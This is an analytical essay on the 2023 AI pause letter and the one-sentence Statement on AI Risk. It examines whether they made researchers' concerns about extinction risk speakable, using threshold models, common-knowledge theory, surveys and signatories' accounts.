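# The 2023 AI pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk as ways to make concern speakable

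## Why worried researchers stayed silent and how a signed statement can change that

In spring 2023, two non-profit organisations published short documents about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and collected signatures, many from people who build it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter and dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, states in 22 words that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter covers a wider range of dangers, including propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation, but does not contain the word "extinction".

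Both documents also let AI researchers sign their names to a worry that some had voiced only in private. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made this an explicit aim, writing above its one-sentence statement that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks. FLI stated no such purpose, so if its letter made the subject easier to raise, that was a by-product of a policy demand.

### The silence before 2023

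David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who later initiated the Statement on AI Risk, gives the most detailed first-hand account of the silence. He took up deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) in 2012, already suspecting that AI might one day replace humanity, and came to Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to being replaced, or had not thought about it. Most had not thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that it would eat the earth and that anything later was hard to predict. The others looked at him as if he were crazy, and he remembers them being surprised that he had a view at all.

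The argument became more public after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and already a leading figure in deep learning, went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger. He posted the interview to the research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an earlier FLI open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and that the field needed a radical change of direction, not just some extra research. The thread drew 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio blamed the worries on too much science fiction, and in conversation pointed out that whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Krueger says that almost everyone he raised the subject with in those years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

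Krueger later made the point more strongly to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He testified that extinction risk was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would damage their careers.

This testimony comes from one committed advocate, years after the events, and he named nobody who lost a post or a grant. The email thread is also somewhat weak evidence of a taboo, since a famous professor spent eleven messages arguing with a master's student. It does suggest that a student who spoke up could expect ridicule and very few allies. Fear for one's career is harder to document, because the people who felt it most would have left the least evidence of it.

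A second witness, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, that even inside the AI community people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many researchers admitted to concern in private. He was speaking about his own organisation's statement, so he is hardly disinterested either. Geoffrey Hinton's case suggests another reason for silence: employees may hesitate to embarrass their employer even if they have little to fear from colleagues. Hinton, whose online course had drawn Krueger into the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could voice his concerns, as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

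Krueger recalls, however, that while some researchers were worried and kept quiet, many more were not worried. In April 2023, between the two documents, he argued in *Facing ai extinction* that his colleagues were indifferent for mainly cultural and historical reasons. After several cycles of hype, most of them had stopped asking what would follow if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They dismissed outsiders who did ask, often without knowing the arguments.

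Any later rise in public concern could reflect disclosure, in which people begin to voice a concern they already held, or persuasion, in which people come to hold a new one. A list of signatures doesn't show which occurred. Bengio, who signed both documents, had argued against the concern in front of his whole laboratory during the years Krueger describes, so his signature reflects a change of mind rather than disclosure.

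### Misjudging colleagues

Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for the kind of misconception Hendrycks complained about, in which many people privately hold a view while each wrongly believes that few others do. The term doesn't apply when people keep quiet but guess correctly what the others think, or when they misjudge one another about a view that hardly anyone holds. The economist Timur Kuran called the behavior that sustains such errors "preference falsification". Under social pressure, people misrepresent in public what they privately prefer, and others take the public record for their private views.

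One survey comes close to testing whether AI researchers were in this state before 2023. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then estimated what percentage of the field would agree. The researchers compared these estimates with respondents' actual views to identify what they call "false sociological beliefs". They analysed replies from 327 active authors, about 5% of those eligible.

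Respondents misjudged some of their colleagues' views by a wide margin. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought existing methods, scaled up, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% thought so. Their guesses about catastrophe were nearly perfect. About 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and the average guess was 37%.

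That is weak evidence for pluralistic ignorance, at least in this part of AI. But an average can look accurate when some people guess far too low and others far too high. The question was also about a nuclear-scale disaster, not extinction, and some respondents said they would have agreed to milder wording. The sample leaned towards Americans and Twitter users. Still, the method was sensitive enough to detect a thirty-point error about scaling, and it showed nothing comparable here.

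Michael and colleagues also describe how a career can suffer without anyone imposing a penalty. A young researcher may avoid a topic they think is important because they expect that the community does not value it and that reviewers will reject the paper. The beliefs of reviewers and hiring committees are the ones that matter to that researcher, who can know that a third of the field is privately uneasy and still not know how any reviewer or committee member will behave when the subject comes up in front of others.

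### From knowing to common knowledge

The researchers' concern was not yet common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* distinguishes this from mutual knowledge, which requires only that each member of a group knows the fact. If every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, they have mutual knowledge, but each may believe that nobody else has heard. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

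David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), based common knowledge on a public event instead of an endless list. A fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs holds, everyone has reason to believe that it holds, and it indicates two things to everyone: the fact itself, and that everyone has reason to believe the state of affairs holds. The classroom announcement is such a state of affairs.

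Robert Aumann's 1976 definition uses sets of possible situations. It starts with the actual situation and adds every other situation that some member of the group cannot rule out. It then repeats this step from each situation added. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation included this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both accounts imply that everyone in the group knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

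Suppose 60% of researchers report being worried in an anonymous survey, and every researcher reads the results alone. They all know the figure, but none can rule out that a colleague missed the paper. In Aumann's terms, the chain therefore soon reaches a situation in which somebody does not know the figure. The survey has produced E(p) but not common knowledge.

Michael and colleagues claim more than this for their own survey. They write that the field was divided over artificial general intelligence and knew that it was divided, and that after publication "we can know that we know". They have a point, because the percentage could become common knowledge if a survey became famous enough or somebody read out the result at a plenary session. But the percentage would not identify anyone who shares the worry, so no researcher could point to a respected colleague who does, and any respondent could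 still scoff at the worry in front of colleagues. Answering in confidence also carries no professional risk, so the total doesn't show how many would stand by their answer before a reviewer or an employer.

Unlike the survey, a public list of names shows who has accepted the consequences of speaking. Because anyone can read the page and newspapers report it, a reader who finds Hinton's name there can assume that colleagues have seen it too, and that they assume the same of the reader. This comes close to common knowledge as Lewis described it. It matters for researchers who will speak only if others do because, as the political scientist Michael Chwe has stressed, people in that position need to know that others are willing to act and that those others can also count on company.

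Nobody works through an infinite series of thoughts about what colleagues know. Paternotte (2011), in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, objects that existing definitions of common knowledge are either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe what such people share, and proposes a more modest version based on Lewis. For a signed statement, a few levels of such thoughts are probably enough. Common knowledge also belongs to a particular group. More than three years after both documents, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that leading researchers estimate the odds of human extinction.

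### Why the first names matter

How a list of signatories grows depends on what each person needs to see before signing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter supplied the standard model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. For a researcher deciding whether to sign, the drawbacks include the ridicule Krueger met, and they shrink as more people sign.

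Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 60 of them are worried about extinction risk. Five of the 60 will sign a public statement alone, 15 will sign once they see 5 names, and 40 will sign once they see 20. The 40 researchers who aren't worried won't sign.

| Names visible | Who signs next | Names afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the 5 who will sign alone | 5 |
| 5 | the 15 who wait for 5 names | 20 |
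| 20 | the 40 who wait for 20 names | 60 |
| 60 | nobody | 60 |

Suppose five researchers would sign a statement with no names on it, 20 would sign if they could see five names, and 60 would sign if they could see 20, with each total including the earlier signers. The list would grow from five names to 20 and then to 60. It stops growing when the number of researchers willing to sign equals the number of names already visible, which in this example happens at 60.

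If one of the first five loses their nerve and decides to wait for 5 names, like the next group, only four people sign. The next group still needs to see 5 names, so the list stops at four, where F(4) = 4. Sixty researchers are as worried as before, and their average threshold has barely moved, from 14.6 to 14.7. But anyone who took the list as a measure of opinion would put the share of worried researchers at 4% instead of 60%. A failed public appeal can therefore make people underestimate how many researchers are worried, which is the problem it was meant to fix.

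In Granovetter's example, a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, so each person sets off the next and everyone acts. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with a threshold of 0 would act.

Organisers can avoid this problem by collecting signatures privately. In the second version of the example, F(60) is still 60, so a list of 60 names would satisfy everybody on it, but a list that starts empty and grows in public never gets that far. Suppose the organisers approach people in confidence and promise to publish only if they reach 25 names. Each of the 60 can then agree safely, since each is sure of at least 24 others, and the list is published with 60 names. If too few people agree, nobody outside hears about the attempt, so no misleadingly small number circulates. The organisers can also show early names to the people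 they approach later, which helps because real thresholds depend on who has signed as well as how many. For a student in Krueger's position in 2013, one supervisor's signature might have mattered more than twenty from strangers.

Such processes are less brittle than the model implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the invented field, one impulsive signer among the 15 would bring the list from 4 names to 5, and the rest would follow. Macy and Evtushenko also examined how collective action can succeed when a group has only a weak interest in the outcome, which is a reason not to treat a long list as a direct measure of how strongly the signers feel.

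### What the model predicts

If the two documents mainly revealed concern that already existed in 2023, researchers should have spoken publicly about extinction risk more often after they appeared. Researchers who had underestimated how many colleagues were worried should also have raised their estimates. Their own views of the risk need not have changed. In the invented field, an anonymous survey would find 60 worried researchers both before and after the list appeared.

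Persuasion would raise that private figure. Both effects can also happen at once, since some of the 40 unworried researchers might reconsider after seeing 60 colleagues' names. New AI systems were also changing minds in the same months, independently of any statement. Language researchers' average guess about their colleagues' concern over catastrophe was already right in 2022, which complicates the second prediction. If that held across AI, estimates of colleagues' concern had little room to rise, and the change should appear mainly in who was willing to speak.

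## The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked the few companies able to train more powerful systems to stop training them immediately for at least six months, though work on existing systems could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit compliance.

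FLI's main reason for the pause was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their developers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, create minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power. FLI wrote, "That point is now." Besides the pause, it called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

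The letter gave a worried researcher plenty to disagree with. If a letter makes six claims and each independently convinces 80% of sympathetic readers, only about 26% will accept all six. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (Coulter, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023). The Center for Data Innovation, a group with funding from Google and other technology companies, warned that a pause would give China an advantage (ITIF, *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’*, 2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on extinction risk, thought the letter too weak and called for an indefinite pause.

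The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the first two objections in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that a pause could apply above some threshold of training computation, since the amount used is a fair proxy for a system's power, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

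### Invitations, forgeries and counts

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signatories, reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. In Granovetter's model, collecting signatures privately in this way protects the first signers. It also let FLI open the list with Bengio's name.

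Shortly before publication, someone shared the embargoed letter on social media, and pranksters began adding names. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates appeared near the top. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell that the organisation had removed both forgeries and tightened its vetting. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule also appeared to have signed. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports forged signatures from the Chinese president Xi Jinping and from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI stopped displaying new names until it could check them, and said it had directly verified the signatures near the top.

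Several people working in AI told Gorrell privately that they were shocked by some of the names and did not trust any of the list. This was a serious problem for a document that might encourage others to speak, because a colleague's signature reassures a hesitant researcher only if the researcher believes it is genuine and expects others to believe so too.

The freeze on displaying names also helps explain why published counts differ so much. News reports on 29 March gave just over 1,100 signatures, and Coulter counted more than 1,800 two days later. In its FAQ, dated that same day, FLI claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but it kept revising the page, so the figures may date from later. FLI was still collecting signatures that it did not yet show. In May, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had "over 50,000" signatures, without giving a source. That was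 probably the number of submissions before vetting, since Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the total at only "more than 30,000" a year after publication. The best available count of accepted signatures is the 31,810 that FLI showed on the letter's page in 2026.

### Who signed

A copy of the list from late March, careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), begins with Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Further down, it lists John Hopfield, who invented an influential early type of neural network, Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and Krueger. Academics fill much of the first few hundred places, but many of them are physicists, philosophers or lawyers. Geoffrey Hinton is not among the first 500 names on this copy, and several newspapers reported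 at the time that he had not signed, though some summaries of the letter wrongly include him.

Few signatures came from the leading labs. The copied list has three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one of them, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded FLI. It also has a design head at Meta and a data scientist at Microsoft. Nobody from OpenAI signed, according to Vice.

An employee of these companies who signed would have been publicly asking their employer to stop its most important project. Their managers also had a reason to refuse, because a lab that paused alone would fall behind. FLI believed that lab leaders would like a pause but felt this pressure. Altman also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

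People in the industry were more willing to sign milder texts. Days after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, published their own warning about AI's risks. One of them was Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI later, but did not request a pause now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". AI had advanced a great deal in the three years between the pause letter and *Pacing the Frontier*, so the milder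 request doesn't fully explain the difference in industry support.

### Hinton and Sutton

Hinton was still at Google in March and gave notice in April. In an interview published on 1 May, he told The New York Times (2023) that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He agreed with much of what FLI was asking for. AFP (2023) quoted him as saying that scientists should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

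He then denied that he had left in order to attack his employer. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes his explanation on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had acted very responsibly. In later tweets, collected by Truth or Fiction, he conceded that he had perhaps over-reacted and was only correcting a nuance. On either account, his job had limited what he was willing to say. He did not describe any threat from Google, so this looks like self-restraint by one of the most eminent people in the field.

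In *Doom, Inc*, Brownell (2023) reports that some of Hinton's former colleagues were angry that he had not spoken up when Google's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs after publishing a paper on the technology's harms. The researchers' case suggests that people who openly criticized AI inside a large company could put their jobs at risk, though these researchers were warning about present harms and not extinction. Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. In 2025, he also signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (BetaKit, *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*).

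Richard Sutton disagreed with the letter and refused to sign it when Bengio approached him. Barto, with whom he wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, did sign. "I wasn't interested at all," Sutton told Brownell. He had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and found their disaster scenarios implausible. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he said. He was also disappointed in Bengio and Hinton, who in his view had "gone to the side of fear" without offering good arguments.

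Sutton saw both 2023 documents as a deliberate effort to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as absurd. He regarded this as manipulation and was "very unhappy with it". Others hoped the letters would have this effect, and a worried researcher could see them as permission to speak.

### What the signatories meant

The best evidence about the signers' motives comes from Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students who wrote their study for a course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, as well as nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions (about 26%). They spoke with 21 of these signatories, and the rest answered through online forms. The interviewees worked on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers,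 law professors and chief executives. Each approved how the paper represented them.

Almost none of the interviewed signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Tegmark later told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either. A large majority of the interviewees also did not share what one anonymous respondent called the letter's "apocalyptic scenario".

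Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. He signed because it was the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but saw that its main signatories could make it influential. Another signatory admitted not having read the whole letter.

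Most wanted to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, hoped to reach regulators, since "a thousand signatures won't make a difference" by themselves. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and believed, though he couldn't prove it, that they had slowed down a little. Others hoped to reach the public. All of them agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the market.

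Their worries ranged from misinformation, job losses and fraud to people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. Several also feared larger disasters. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, worried that criminals could use AI to make poisons that kill large numbers of people. Vardi was among those who suggested regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though he also said that "doomsday is not upon us". Unlike most, James Koppel, a software engineer, put extinction first, arguing that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

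Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is small and self-selected, and their course paper was not peer-reviewed. People with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. The interviews also took place after weeks of public criticism, when signatories had some reason to distance themselves from talk of doomsday. The study can't show what share of the early signers feared extinction, let alone what share of all 31,810. But the interviewees were among the experts whose names gave the letter its authority, and their answers show that signing it did not imply that fear.

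Vardi signed the letter in March 2023, but he did not think AI might soon kill everyone. Neither did Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico. Brena told Brownell that he signed because he was worried about job losses and companies taking people's data without consent, and that he considered the idea of AI wiping out humanity poorly founded in science. When FLI invited him to sign the Statement on AI Risk two months later, he declined.

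A signature on the pause letter was therefore good evidence that someone wanted more caution and more public attention to AI, but weak evidence that they believed in extinction risk. A missing signature was also ambiguous, since Hinton worried about control but didn't sign, while Sutton didn't sign because he thought the worry was baseless. Researchers who used the list to estimate how many colleagues shared their fear of extinction could have guessed too high or too low.

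### Hype and present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The first work listed in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described the letter as "dripping" with AI hype. In tweets quoted by Vice, she wrote that she and her co-authors had warned against a headlong rush to ever larger models, but never because AI was too powerful. They were concerned about the concentration of power, systems that reproduce oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments.

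All four authors agreed that it was "indeed time to act", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted action against the exploitative practices of AI companies, and dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. Gebru separately pointed out that FLI wanted to pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 but neglected many concerns about GPT-4 itself, including the underpaid workers and mass data theft behind current AI.

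Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also criticised the letter in an essay with Sayash Kapoor, called its questions about replacing humanity and losing control "nonsense". In comments again quoted in Vice, he objected that people had repeatedly used long-term concerns to divert attention from present harms, though he did not reject those concerns altogether. He expected the exaggeration to make companies lock their models down further, making security flaws harder to fix.

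Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher FLI had cited, agreed with some points in the letter. But she told Coulter that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. Tegmark replied that citing researchers meant only that they endorsed the sentence that cited them. Hendrycks, whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter.

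The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that discrimination, misinformation, concentrated power and harm to workers were also deeply concerning, and that working on them did not exclude working on future risks. It answered the charge of hype by saying that AI was already competitive with humans at a wide variety of tasks. It assumed that systems able to match people at almost any task were possible, and sooner than many expected, but admitted that it might be wrong.

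That reply is partly fair, since liability and independent audits, both on FLI's list of demands, would also help with present harms. Gebru's objection still stands, however, because the pause itself would have left GPT-4 on the market. The signatories were also closer to the critics than the quarrel suggested. Winfield, for example, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in Kenya. But researchers who feared extinction could now see respected colleagues publicly dismissing such fears as hype, which gave the more cautious among them another reason to keep quiet.

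## The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It had no deadline or list of demands, so critics had much less to object to than in the pause letter, and sympathetic readers had only one claim to accept.

The idea came from David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge. He told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. CAIS coordinated the signatures and hosted the list.

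In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reports that Hendrycks kept the statement short because experts worried about AI might disagree about the specific dangers and what to do about them, and a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

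That description fits some signatories better than others. Hinton had been warning about AI in the newspapers for a month, and Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong". Both had already aired the worry that the statement put more starkly. If signing was a disclosure for anyone, it was more likely for the lesser-known lab employees further down the list, though we can't confirm this from their names alone.

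In the statement's preamble, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that it also wanted to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who took the most severe risks seriously. CAIS could achieve this aim even if no government acted, as long as researchers read the signatories' names and knew that their colleagues had read them too.

### How CAIS gathered the names

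CAIS first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton. Roose reports that it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed. FLI then helped spread it. In late May, Max Tegmark emailed Ramón Brena, the retired researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". According to Brownell, Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about AI's most severe risks.

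In Granovetter's terms, that subject line was aimed at people with high thresholds. Brena could see three famous names before he opened the message. One of them, Dario Amodei, ran the AI company Anthropic, so anyone in the industry who received a similar email would know that at least one head of an AI lab had no objection.

Richard Sutton, who had turned down the pause letter, was not invited to sign the statement. He guessed that the organisers already knew what he would say. If he was right, they were recruiting people they expected to agree. That is normal for a petition, but it means that nobody can use the list of signatories to estimate what share of the field was worried.

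CAIS also avoided the forgeries that had damaged the pause letter. It confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Altman and Bill Gates, whose names pranksters had added to FLI's letter, did sign the CAIS statement.

### Who signed

Roose reported more than 350 signatories on the day of publication. A copy of the list from the next day, 31 May, has about 376 names. The Center for AI Safety labelled about 160 of them "AI Scientists" and the rest "Other Notable Figures". It applied these labels loosely, listing Altman as a notable figure and Tegmark, a physicist by training, as an AI scientist.

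The biggest change from March was that many people at the AI labs signed, when very few had signed the pause letter. The May list has 33 people from Google DeepMind, 15 from OpenAI, 10 from Anthropic and two from Microsoft. They include the chief executives of the first three companies and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. CAIS asked them only to agree that a danger deserved attention, not to stop their work as FLI had.

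Still, roughly 110 of the 160 AI scientists worked outside the three labs, most of them at universities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed, as did Andrew Barto and several scientists in China, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The notable figures included Martin Hellman, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, more than a dozen physicists, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes.

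The short text also brought together people who had disagreed about the pause letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen signed despite having criticized the letter in March. CAIS's sentence does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so it is compatible with her view that AI can be dangerous without human-level intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had considered the pause letter far too weak, also signed.

### LeCun, Meta and Brena

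Yann LeCun of Meta, who shares credit with Hinton and Bengio for the revival of neural networks and won the Turing Award with them, did not sign the statement. He replied on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, mainly because it did not exist yet. He thought it premature to discuss making such systems safe before anyone had a basic design for one as capable as a dog.

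Nobody from Meta appears on the list of 31 May. CAIS noted in its press release that the company's leaders had not signed, and The Decoder also reported their absence. Before May, most AI executives never mentioned extinction, but once the heads of three rival labs had signed, silence at Meta looked like a position. LeCun readily explained his, but nobody can tell whether most of the other researchers who did not sign disagreed, were afraid to sign or never received the email.

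Brena thought about it and declined to sign. "I stayed with the feeling that something was off about this one," he told Brownell. Besides doubting the science, he feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. He also found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. The pause letter's request was far more drastic, but he could support it without fearing extinction, whereas he had no other reason to sign the May statement.

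### How worried does a signatory have to be?

People who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign CAIS's sentence without contradicting themselves. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance means 8 million expected deaths, which is a respectable reason to rank AI with pandemics.

The philosopher Huw Price, one of the signatories, has defended an even lower bar for taking a risk seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses the accident rate in commercial aviation, very roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could destroy the species. By that standard, a researcher who put the chance of extinction at one in a million would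 still find it ten times too high.

A familiar objection is that such reasoning would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable point in general, but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people have put forward are far from tiny and leading scientists in the field are among those raising the alarm. That may be so, but readers have to get the probabilities from somewhere else, since CAIS did not ask its signatories for any.

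Signatories of the statement did not have to say when the danger might arrive. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the sentence did not explain what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, or who should deal with them. The Columbia Journalism Review attributed the statement's brevity to the signatories' disagreement about what the threat might look like and how to stop it.

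The statement's vagueness allowed the security expert Bruce Schneier to sign it even though he did not believe AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He explained this on 1 June, two days after the statement appeared, in a blog post titled *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he also regarded as serious risks but no cause for panic, and had thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". Newspaper headlines about extinction surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

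CAIS's publicity did go further than the statement, though it is hard to sympathise fully with a signatory who overlooked the most important of the statement's 22 words. The press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of two risks. The signatories had agreed only that both deserved to be global priorities, so someone like Price could accept the statement and still reject that comparison.

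Schneier also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, three critics who believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance. This was their opinion, and nobody could check it without surveying the signatories. By October, Schneier on Security (2023) had published an essay that called "hype about hypothetical existential risks" "a misguided bet with our future".

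Readers learn much more from an explicit estimate. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Fortune, 2026). If CAIS had asked signatories for a number and a date in 2023, it would probably have collected far fewer names.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics quickly made the same complaint about the statement as they had about the pause letter. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* summarised the existing problems they cited as algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and the environmental cost of computing. Emily Bender argued the point again, with Alex Hanna, in Scientific American, and a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

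Hendrycks had tried to head this off. In the press release he listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks that society had to address, and elsewhere he argued that societies can manage several risks at once. Price made a similar reply to Nature, adding that regulators need to consider near and distant risks together because decisions made now may limit later choices. But he admitted that time and money are finite, so being able to manage both doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

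Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

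The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

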